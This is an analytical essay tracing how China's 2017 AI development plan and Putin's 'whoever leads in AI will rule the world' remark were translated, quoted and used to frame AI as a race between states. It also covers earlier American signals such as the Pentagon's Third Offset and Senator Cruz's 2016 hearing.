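# How China's 2017 AI plan and Putin's remark on AI leadership turned AI competition into a race between states

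## How AI competition was described before July 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a programme for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. On 1 September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever becomes the leader in AI will become the ruler of the world. Western reporters, analysts, officials and companies soon cited the plan and the remark as proof that AI was a race between countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to China to 2017, and begins with the plan. That date can be checked against what officials and reporters said about AI before the plan's release, when some of them had been naming China and Russia as rivals for well over a year.

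### Terms

Framing means describing an issue so that some features stand out and certain responses seem natural. A reporter who calls an increase in immigration a "flood" makes barriers sound like the obvious solution. State-race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them can win, as in "China will beat America to AI by 2030".

Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used a broader "competition" frame that covers any talk of a race between two or more actors, including companies. It includes both a "battle for talent" between two firms and a "Cold War" between two governments. The frame's share of AI articles in three news sources peaked in 2015, but that figure alone does not show who the competitors were.

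In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Writers on AI often use the phrase far more loosely. Two countries that both subsidise speech recognition for call centres are not in an arms race, even if journalists describe it as one.

Securitisation, a term from international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. For example, the foreign purchase of a software company is usually judged on whether it would raise prices. A minister who instead blocks the purchase because it would endanger the nation has securitised it.

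A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has its effects through wide use across the economy. CSET's researchers classify AI as one. The idea of a race fits such a technology poorly, because nobody won a race for electricity and it is hard to say what winning would have meant.

### A contest for researchers

Between 2012 and 2017 the most visible competition in AI was between companies trying to hire researchers. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his 2016 testimony to the US Senate, the co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI traced the AI boom to ImageNet, an academic image-recognition contest. A university team won it in 2012 with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The three winners formed a start-up, and industry hired them. By 2016 two of them worked at Google and the third, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to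 found OpenAI.

Companies were drawing staff away from universities. Andrew Moore, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, said it was not unusual for 10 to 20 percent of the staff he hired to take leave for a company or a start-up.

 Brockman repeated the estimate to the senators and asked them to let universities pay more competitive salaries out of federal grants.

Companies also bought laboratories. Google acquired DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014. OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, as its chairs. Brockman said that industry laboratories still published their basic research, partly because top scientists wanted to publish, but held back the details of products. DeepMind, for instance, published the methods that had mastered Atari video games, but not how it had used them to run Google's data centres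 more efficiently. The Chinese search company Baidu had also opened laboratories in the United States and begun to publish. Brockman was asking for public research money, so he had reason to present openness as an American strength, but hiring and publishing did both cross borders, which a description of AI as a competition between nations leaves out.

Early writing on AI safety was just as general about who was competing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled "teams" tempted to skimp on safety to build powerful AI first.

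### The Pentagon's Third Offset

The US Department of Defense already saw its technological rivals as states. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that the military's technological edge was eroding and announced an initiative to restore it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the technologies he listed included robotics, autonomous systems and big data. The effort became known as the Third Offset. In Pentagon usage, to offset is to make up for an enemy's strength with a different strength. In the 1950s the United States used battlefield nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet-bloc armies, and from the 1970s it turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth. The Third Offset was meant to counter the missiles and air defences that China and Russia had built up while American forces were busy in Iraq and Afghanistan.

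Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI at the centre when he told a Washington think tank that advances in AI and autonomy would let people and machines fight as teams (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). He said that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and that Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, expected robotic units that could soon conduct operations on their own. He also quoted the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon: "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not." Defense One (2015), a defence news site, reported that the Pentagon was "rushing to keep up" with the Russians and Chinese.

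In the speech, Work cited a Bank of America Merrill Lynch study that advised businesses to adopt intelligent machines early or lose ground to their competitors. He then extended this advice from businesses to armies, saying that the study's conclusion "applies directly to the military competition we find ourselves in".

Even so, Work was talking about AI on the battlefield, a narrower subject than a race to lead the world in AI. He told his audience that commerce was driving AI, so everybody would be able to get it, and that the United States should not count on a lasting advantage. He still wanted his country "prepared to dominate" the race.

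The idea did not spread far at first, judging by *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon's history office. It describes the belief that China and Russia were strategic competitors as still "somewhat heretical" when the Third Offset began. It also found that the effort's leaders disagreed about the technology. Work usually named AI, while others, and sometimes Work himself, did not mind which inventions came out of it. By May 2016, Work was giving a short version of the strategy based entirely on AI and autonomy, as Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported.

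### Washington in the autumn of 2016

President Barack Obama's White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and their tone was much milder. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federal AI research, on which the government had spent about $1.1 billion in unclassified money in 2015. Its first strategy was long-term investment so that the country could "remain a world leader in AI", a phrase that allows for other leaders. The White House also recommended that the government monitor AI progress abroad. It listed Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, but not China, as countries with which American officials were already discussing AI research.

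Two charts caught the press's attention. The Council's staff had searched a journal database for articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", the methods behind the boom, and sorted them by nation. The United States no longer led in the number of articles or in the number that other researchers had cited at least once. The Council took this as a sign that research was becoming more global. The technology site Futurism went further with the headline *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*.

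A count of articles containing two phrases doesn't support that headline, because it is a poor measure of quality and covers only one branch of the field. China's high output wasn't new either. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) searched a different database for a wide range of AI terms and found that China's yearly output of papers in English first matched America's between 2008 and 2009. It found no sign in the data that a competitive relationship was beginning. The two research communities seemed closely linked, and China's choice of topics, which had trailed America's for years, had come into line with it since 2010. By these figures, which leave out papers in Chinese and ignore citations, China had been publishing at America's rate for most of a decade without anyone in Washington calling it a race.

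On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, opened the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. His office published his remarks in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He said the United States led in AI but that this could soon change, and warned that "ceding leadership" to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have implications for national security. Cruz thus described AI competition as a race between states and began to treat it as a security issue, naming both countries about eight months before China's plan and nine months before Putin's remark.

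Cruz had made the same move as Work. He cited a Wall Street Journal passage saying that China's internet industry wanted to compete head-to-head in AI with "the U.S. and other tech powerhouses". The passage already set an industry against a country, and in his next sentence Cruz replaced the industry with the Chinese government. These few lines shouldn't be given too much weight, since most of his statement concerned medicine, transport, growth and jobs. But The Hill reported that expert witnesses shared his concern, and Brockman, who wanted countries to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research", also told the senators that the United States must lead.

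In May 2017, Paul Mozur and John Markoff of the New York Times wrote that China's AI ambitions combined "the most far-out sci-fi ideas with the needs of an authoritarian state". The business site ImpactAlpha was still quoting the line after the plan came out. Meanwhile, Chinese investors were buying into Silicon Valley start-ups. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), written within two weeks of the plan's release, describes an American debate already in progress over whether the government should review more of those investments, particularly in AI.

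### AlphaGo

The best-known story about the origins of the race concerns Go, a board game that is thousands of years old and has a special place in Chinese culture. Go was a famously hard problem for computer scientists because good play depends more on judgement than in chess. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the best programs before 2015 had reached only amateur level, and Musk said in 2016 that experts had thought a victory over a top professional was ten years away. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, then the best player in the world. According to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

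Many writers have since called these matches China's "Sputnik moment". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the shock pushed the United States into the spending that put people on the Moon. By this account, the AlphaGo matches shocked Beijing into producing the plan.

The evidence that the Go defeats played a role in the plan is thin. Quartz, reporting on the plan in July 2017, attributed the claim to the New York Times, which had it from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. Axios took the phrase "Sputnik moment" from the same newspaper, and an August article published by CNAS (2017), the think tank where Work had spoken, relied on the same two professors. All three reports therefore go back to one source. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later made the story famous in his book *AI Superpowers*, but he was only an observer of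 the government's decision.

Accounts also differ on which match mattered. Kai-Fu Lee cites Ke Jie's, while an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites Lee Sedol's in March 2016. The earlier match is more plausible, because the State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017, about six weeks after Ke lost. That is very little time for a programme of that size. But Chinese AI policy began before either match. In May 2016 Chinese officials issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET) to carry out a State Council campaign from 2015. It aimed to bring Chinese AI technology and industry level with the rest of the world by 2018. In February 2017, three months before Ke's match in Wuzhen, the country's economic planners agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory under Baidu.

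Not everyone in Wuzhen felt a shock. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go there, told MIT Technology Review that he had sensed a crisis after the 2016 match, but that by 2017 he was thinking about how AI could help his pupils. One teacher's reaction is not evidence of how the State Council reacted. At most, the evidence supports the view of two people close to officials that AlphaGo raised the priority of work the officials were already doing.

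Comparing AlphaGo to Sputnik, which a government had launched, helped frame AI as a contest between states. It treated the success of a London laboratory with an American corporate owner as a country's achievement. By July 2017 a deputy defence secretary, a senator and several reporters had each made that kind of substitution, mostly for audiences who followed defence or technology closely. The remaining question is whether China's plan and Putin's remark began the state-race framing for everyone else, sped up a change already under way, or only gave the framing two sources that anyone could quote.

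## What China's plan says and how it was translated

Most foreign readers of China's plan concentrated on its goals, which are a small part of the text. In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, counted 530 words on goals and 6,704 on tasks in an English translation. The goal for 2030 contains an ambiguous phrase, and how much the plan sounds like the announcement of a race depends partly on how the translator renders it.

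### Three steps to 2030

Researchers writing in English have often relied on DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by the specialists Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published it on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the plan's release.

The State Council divided the work into three steps. Each has an aim for the technology, a target for the size of the "core" AI industry and a much larger target for related industries.

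| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

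Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that these figures measure gross output, meaning an industry's sales to final customers plus its sales to other industries. The government's English summary, the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), likewise gave the 2030 target as "total output value". Gross output counts a sensor once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the robot that contains it, so these totals are not directly comparable with national income.

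The plan also does not define the line between core and related industries, so Ding borrowed a definition from the 2016 "Internet+" AI plan. In that plan, the core covers basic research in fields such as deep learning, the development of chips and sensors, and applied work such as computer vision. It excludes smart cars, wearable devices and robots.

The targets were ambitious on any definition. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) compared the 2020 target with an estimate by the research firm iiMedia, which put the industry at 15.2 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, China was planning for tenfold growth in three years. Ding made the same calculation but warned that the State Council might have started from a different estimate. The 2025 target for the core industry, about $60 billion, was almost half the highest forecast he cited for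 the global AI market that year. The lowest was $644 million, so the forecasts varied too widely to be a reliable guide.

### Competition and defence

Passages on the plan's first pages can be read as describing a race. The State Council wrote that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries already treated it as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security. It concluded that China had to plan at the national level and build a "first-mover advantage", with the goal of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030.

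The plan lists national defence, the economy and society as the three areas into which China wants to integrate AI. A separate chapter deals with civil-military integration, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. Research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry are to keep in regular contact, and civilian scientists are to take part in major defence projects. The armed forces are to use AI in command and decision-making, in equipment and in war-gaming, which DigiChina translated literally as "military deduction". Technology from defence laboratories is also to be used in civilian products.

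The State Council used the language of rivalry in the original Chinese, but it did not name the United States or any other rival, and compared China with "developed countries" in general. Its usual word for competition is *jingzheng*, an ordinary term that covers firms as well as states. *Jingsai*, the word for "race" in the Chinese term for "arms race", occurs once, where the State Council supports AI contests to interest the public in science.

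### Companies, open source and weak points

Western accounts seldom quoted the plan's basic principles, one of which is "Market-Dominant". Under this principle, companies are to choose the technical routes and take the main part in setting product standards, while the government remains responsible for planning, security, regulation and ethical rules. The plan is still hardly a free-market programme, since another principle treats the socialist system's ability to concentrate its forces on big projects as a strength. But the market principle reflected the work companies were already doing. Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich wrote in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

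The plan has no total budget either. The State Council asked for money from public funds, existing government investment funds, venture capital and the stock market without saying how much should come from each. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which compares national AI strategies, lists China's funding as "N/A".

Another principle, "Open-Source and Open", promotes shared software and joint research between companies and universities. The State Council also invited foreign companies to open research centres in China and encouraged Chinese companies to work with leading laboratories abroad. These policies are hard to reconcile with the idea of two national programmes closed off from each other. But the paragraph on openness also contains the principle of civil-military integration, so the sharing it promotes includes sharing with the armed forces. Quoting either half of the paragraph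 alone would be equally misleading.

The State Council claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in published papers and patents. But it also acknowledged that China had produced no major original results, that its researchers and companies lacked international influence, and that its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". The Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), describes the gap with developed countries as "relatively large" in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and several other areas. DigiChina's translation lists these areas but leaves out the size of the gap.

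### Safety, law and ethics

Each of the three steps also includes rules. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas of AI. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI law and the ability to assess and control the technology's risks, and by 2030 a more complete system. The Chinese word for what officials would assess is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's translators chose "security" in the 2025 target and "safe" in the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

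In the plan, the State Council called for research into who should bear civil and criminal liability when an AI system does harm. It wanted rules for self-driving cars and service robots soon, because those products were closest to use. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the products. They were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also wanted to work with other countries on shared problems, including "robot alienation", which seems to mean robots escaping human purposes.

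DigiChina's English translation makes ethics a little less visible than it is in the Chinese original. In two places the translators wrote "theories" or "theoretical" where the original has *lunli*, "ethics", apparently mistaking it for the similar word *lilun*, "theory". One of these is in the list of dangers near the beginning, where AI's effect on "law and social ethics" became its effect on "legal and social theories". The translation still mentions ethics many times elsewhere. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats the plan as the point at which the government began to state its intention to deal with ethical problems in AI.

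The plan also had harsher aims than these commitments suggest. The State Council expected AI to monitor "group cognition and psychological changes" and to play an "irreplaceable" part in maintaining social stability. The "controllable" AI it wanted would therefore also help the government control society.

### "The primary" or "one of the major"

In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. But in an English explainer from the state newspaper China Daily, *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan*, the goal is for China to be "one of the major" AI innovation centres.

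The State Council's phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and its nouns usually look the same in the singular and the plural, so the grammar doesn't show whether the phrase means "the main centre" or "a main centre". The adjective *zhuyao* (主要) is also ambiguous, because it can mean "main" or "major".

The plan uses the word both ways elsewhere. In the passage on international competition, the same opening words, *shijie zhuyao*, describe the countries that were investing in AI, so the meaning has to be plural. DigiChina's translators wrote "the world's major developed countries". In the goal for 2025, however, AI becomes the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, which the translators rendered as "the main driving force". The end of the 2030 sentence slightly favours the weaker reading, because it says that success will help China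 join the front ranks of innovative countries, which can include several countries.

Chinese outlets writing in English worded the plan's goal differently from one another. On the day of the plan's release, the State Council's English summary gave the goal as becoming "a global innovation center". Caixin Global, a private business outlet, wrote "a major center" the next day. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), from the state news agency, used the same words. But Wang's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), from the state broadcaster CGTN, used "the world's premier". A Chinese state source had therefore published the stronger version more than a week before DigiChina's translation appeared.

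Specialists have also tended to choose the stronger wording. In the analysis that Creemers and colleagues published with the translation, Kania wrote of a "premier innovation center". Ding also chose "primary" in his own translation of the targets, and described the final step as "achieving primacy in AI innovation". The text supports their choice, because the same sentence sets the goal of world-leading levels and the phrase "commanding heights" appears shortly afterwards. Chinese officials had a reason to sound modest in English. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told Xinhua that the plan was not aimed at challenging the status of "certain countries". A softer phrase in a state newspaper may reflect that diplomacy as much as the meaning of the Chinese.

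The difference matters because only one place can be the world's primary centre, and a plan to become it is a challenge to the United States, the current leader. Several places can be major centres at once, as London, New York and Hong Kong are in finance, so China could become one without displacing another country. Under either reading, the goal concerns where innovation takes place. It does not mention dominating other countries, and an innovation centre can house foreign laboratories.

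Later writers sometimes stretched the phrase further. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), China aimed to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology, a wording that quotes "primary" but omits the innovation centre. Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more careful and wrote of an ambition to become "a global leader". The Chinese text alone supports little more than that, because although the State Council wanted China at the front by 2030, it is open to interpretation whether it wanted China to be the only leader.

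### A notice to officials

The plan is State Council Document No. 35 of 2017, which went to provincial governments and central ministries. It is neither a law nor a treaty, and the State Council did not write it mainly for foreigners. In a covering note, the State Council tells the recipients to "please carefully implement" the plan. That wording comes from a second English version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which the Foundation for Law and International Affairs produced. Officials learn from a document of this kind what their superiors now consider important, and lower levels of government work out much of the detail later.

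DigiChina's translators worked on the text together but came to different views of it. In his part of a brief written with colleagues, Creemers placed the plan in a long tradition of central planning, in which Chinese leaders begin with what they consider the country's fundamental problem and derive smaller problems from it. In 2017 they saw it as productivity lagging behind people's material needs. AI was supposed to help with many of the smaller problems, from the cost of health care in an ageing country to city traffic. Creemers therefore called the plan "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear objective and the plan had a "Santa's list" of them. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He also warned against dismissing the plan as mere words, because officials had put real political capital behind it and would fund it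 with real money.

Triolo and Webster saw the plan as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and had found a way to stay relevant. They also doubted that a country could lead in AI as a whole. A company with the best language software for Chinese users, for example, could not necessarily sell it in other languages. Kania took the ambition more seriously than the others, arguing that the plan's detail and funding made it more than rhetoric and that China might surpass the United States. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later presented the three views together without choosing between them.

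The clearest example of how a ministry carries out such a plan came in December 2017, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows how it turned the State Council's general goals into numbers for 2020:

- Face-recognition systems should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex moving scenes.
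- Chinese speech recognition should reach an average accuracy of 96 percent.
- Translation software should be more than 85 percent accurate between Chinese and English.
- A chip for running neural networks in data centres should perform 128 trillion calculations a second.
- Smart televisions should make up more than 90 percent of the television market.

According to Ding, the ministry brought together 30 leading companies to work out its indicators, so the industry helped set its own targets. Few of the targets seem aimed at winning a contest for world leadership. The ministry also wanted drone cameras to hold steady to within 0.005 degrees and digital workshops to cut their operating costs by 20 percent. Chips are a partial exception, because Ding reports that the science ministry, in a separate project, set out to beat an American chip, Nvidia's M40, twentyfold on performance and energy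 efficiency.

Other ministries followed with their own plans. The education ministry wrote one for universities "specifically to implement" the State Council's plan, according to the opening lines of CSET's translation, *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The ministries were also competing with each other. The "Internet+" plan of 2016 had put four agencies in charge of promoting the AI industry, but the State Council placed the new implementation office in only one of them, the science ministry. Ding found that 15 offices had a part in the work by the time the implementation office opened.

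The plan also relied heavily on local officials. In MacroPolo, Sheehan contrasted it with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built. AI depended on private companies, so the central government issued what he called a "wish list" of technologies, from maritime robots to smart fisheries, and let mayors and governors decide which to pursue. They had a reason to try, because the Communist Party promotes officials partly on their results and AI had become a new way to stand out.

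Sheehan gives varied examples of the results. A district police force in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people across security cameras. An economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. A university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought that Beijing had accepted this in order to get the other results.

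Ding described the idea that China's approach is "top-down and monolithic" as one of the myths about the plan, and returned to the subject in Nesta's *Promoting nationally, acting locally*. Adam Bartley, however, argues that the party has since tightened its control over strategic technologies, and that local governments and private firms face growing pressure to serve national security goals. Ding's description of a less centralized approach fits the plan's first years better than later ones.

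### Earlier plans, Chinese and American

Chinese AI planning began before July 2017, contrary to another myth that Ding identifies. Many of the plan's methods go back to a 2006 science programme, which set up 16 "megaprojects" in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors and called for China to rely more on its own inventions. In 2016 a national plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government gave AI its own megaproject, and in June the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund. The State Council's July plan combined these efforts and made AI a national priority. The Carnegie Endowment similarly traces the plan to the leadership's economic strategy at the time, which sought new sources of growth.

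The plan drew partly on the example of foreign governments. The State Council justified it by pointing to the strategies that developed countries were already issuing. According to Ding, Chinese defence analysts followed the Pentagon's Third Offset closely after 2014, and China's armed forces responded by investing more in AI. Searches for AI on Baidu jumped when the Obama White House began to publish its AI reports in October 2016. Some analysts concluded from similarities between those reports and the plan that its drafters knew the reports well.

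A 2017 Chinese book, written by people at the technology company Tencent's research institute and at an institute under the industry ministry, gives a sense of how people close to policy saw other countries. In Ding's translation, it describes America as defending its lead and Britain as unwilling to fall behind, and says that China should go from "running after" to "setting the pace". The book treats AI as a field in which countries lead or follow, but it places China among several followers of the United States and credits Canada with having a national strategy first.

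Ding was cautious about how much to read into this. Analysts often assume that a foreign government thinks as they do, and Americans may see American influence because they expect to find it. Still, the plan's drafters had cited developed countries' plans as a reason for their own before Americans began citing China's plan as a reason to compete.

### What became of the targets

China's leaders seem to have believed that in 2018 they had already met the main goal for 2020, to be in step with the world's advanced level. *China’s Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push* takes this from a 2019 report by the analyst Gregory Allen. But in 2018 Ding also estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability, based on its hardware, data, research and commercial AI sector, and China scored 17 to the United States' 33. China led only in data, and would have drawn level only if data had counted more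 than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding called the index a first estimate. Both judgements can be right, because a country can keep pace in many applications and still have half the leader's overall capacity.

It is harder to judge whether the industry reached its target size, because that depends on which companies count as core. A total that included makers of smart cars would reach 400 billion yuan much sooner than one that covered only algorithms and chips. Writing in MacroPolo, Sheehan expected the economic goals to be easier to meet than the scientific ones. Subsidies and public contracts can speed up the spread of a technology that already works, but they don't reliably produce breakthroughs.

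China's record on rules is uneven. The Carnegie Endowment describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The first ethical norms, the Beijing AI Principles, appeared on schedule in May 2019. Binding rules came later, including a 2023 regulation on generative AI that Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, counts among the most important Chinese AI policies. China had some AI regulation in place before the 2025 deadline.

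The plan's most demanding goal for 2025 was for AI to become the main driver of industrial upgrading. That requires factories, hospitals and farms to adopt AI on a large scale, whatever the best laboratories achieve. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding found that China was weak at this kind of adoption. Chinese businesses had been slow to take up earlier digital technologies, regulation stood in the way, and too few people had the right skills. Ding has also said, in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that people overestimate China's AI capabilities partly because of the 2017 plan.

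## What Putin said and what the headlines left out

Putin made his remark about AI six weeks after China released its plan. It was one sentence in a televised lesson for schoolchildren. It reached English-speaking readers through short news reports, several of which changed it or left out what he said around it.

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

The Russian school year begins on 1 September, celebrated as the Day of Knowledge. On that day in 2017, Putin gave a "national open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. Schools across the country could watch the lesson, which accompanied a careers forum. According to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), large Russian enterprises, including the space agency Roskosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom, were to help talented pupils choose careers.

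The Kremlin's official English record, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), gives the expected audience as more than a million children. They watched videos about nuclear-powered icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. Putin then urged them to choose a profession early. The promising fields he listed included space exploration, new energy sources, transport and cognitive science, but not AI.

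Putin did mention competition between countries. He said some had far more people than Russia and some had more effective technology, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty and improve people's lives. He wanted the pupils to do better than "our competitors all over the world", and added that he did not mean enemies.

In *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, published the same day as the lesson, Sherwin (2017) covered it for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle as domestic politics and didn't mention AI. Regional elections were due later that month and a presidential election in March 2018. Thousands of Russians, many of them young, had protested against corruption that spring. Alexander Baunov, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office, told Sherwin there was "no doubt" that the lesson was part of Putin's campaign.

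### Where the sentence comes from

The Kremlin's transcript covers only Putin's opening remarks, so it lacks the sentence about AI, which he said later in the event. The English versions come from journalists, chiefly at RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, and the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. RT's *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world* gives the sentence as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." AP's *Putin* (2017) has "the one who" instead of "whoever". The two translations otherwise barely differ, and neither names a country.

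Between them, the news reports also contain most of what Putin said around the sentence:

- AI is the future of all humankind, and not only of Russia.
- It brings "colossal opportunities" as well as threats that are hard to predict.
- Nobody should have a monopoly in the field.
- If Russia becomes the leader, it will share its know-how with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology.
- Drones will fight future wars, and a side whose drones have lost "will have no other choice but to surrender".

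The forecast about drones appears in the longer version of the agency's story, which the Australian broadcaster SBS published (SBS's *Putin*). The forecast makes the remark more warlike, while the points about monopoly and sharing make it less so. Reporters who quoted only the sentence about ruling the world left out evidence for both readings.

The offer to share was also less generous than it may sound. Rosatom sells nuclear power stations to other countries and supplies the fuel. A country that shared AI on the same terms could keep its customers dependent.

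RT's journalists altered Putin's remark in the same article that quoted it. Their headline shortened the sentence but kept it in quotation marks, and their first paragraph had him saying that whoever masters AI "first" will rule the world, although "first" doesn't appear in the sentence they quoted. The addition matters because it suggests a finishing line, when a leader can still fall behind. AP's opening paragraph similarly replaced becoming the leader with reaching "a breakthrough".

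Some later writers have quoted the short version as Putin's own words. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, quotes RT's headline as Putin's statement. The French research institute Ifri (2020) put another wording in quotation marks.

Other accounts quoted Putin's lines about humankind and ruling the world but left out the sentence between them, on opportunities and threats. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opens by joining the two lines directly. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, replaces the missing sentence with an ellipsis. Within weeks of the remark, Axios's *Russia, AI, and the future of war* reported that it had rattled Elon Musk and many others, and that Putin's more reassuring words were "lost in the din".

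### Who "whoever" was

Several outlets replaced Putin's "whoever" with a country. GantNews, an American local news site, wrote that "the country that takes the lead" would rule, two paragraphs above a quotation beginning with "Whoever". Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* referred to "the country that masters" AI and added that this country would also be the "leader in military might", a phrase that is not in the agency quotation printed below it. Android Authority's headline used "the nation", and Firstpost's used "country".

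*Putin*, an article in the trade publication AIwire, was more careful, describing the leader as "presumably" a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. AIwire was working from AP's story and had no better access to the speech than anyone else. It wrongly placed the meeting in Moscow, apparently because of AP's dateline.

Putin probably had countries in mind. He had begun the lesson by comparing Russia with other countries, and his promise to share began with "If we become leaders", which treats Russia as a possible leader. A forecast about war also suggests he meant states. But GantNews reports that he warned against a monopoly in any one "pair of hands", which could just as easily mean a company's. "The country that" is a reasonable guess at his meaning, but the outlets that used the phrase presented it as something he said.

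His claim about the leader in AI is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with the remark and describes it as the moment when AI moved from laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" to the forefront of international politics. That gives Putin too much credit, given what Robert Work and Ted Cruz had already said publicly about Russia and China. But the article does treat the remark as a claim about power between states, which fits Putin's comments on competition and drones.

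Meyer (2017) took a milder view in his Fortune article, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He wrote that some "more excitable outlets" had reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world, when Putin had in fact called a monopoly undesirable. Meyer compared this warning with Nick Bostrom's and Musk's fear that AI might one day improve so fast that the leading project's rivals could never catch up. The comparison is loose, because Putin doesn't discuss AI of that kind in any of the reports. His examples of new technology were drones and machines that people operate with their eyes.

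Ifri called the sentence "hyperbole" and pointed out that Putin was speaking to students. A president who wants teenagers to choose careers in science has reason to exaggerate. But Putin made nearly the same claim in 2019 at a meeting about government policy, so he wasn't only trying to impress schoolchildren.

### Russia's position in 2017

The remark revealed little about what Russia would do. Reports of the lesson don't mention Putin announcing a budget, target or new agency for AI, and Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019.

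Russia was also a poor candidate for world leadership in AI. According to CSET's *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, it lagged behind the United States and China in hardware, data, talent and investment. CSET found 7,095 English-language papers by Russian scientists in AI and related fields over those nine years, an average of fewer than 800 a year. Yearly output had grown more than sixfold but remained low compared with that of the United States and China. In *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, Dear (2019) compared Putin's words with Russia's economy and concluded that neither its small commercial software industry nor its state-run research was likely to support the Kremlin's ambitions.

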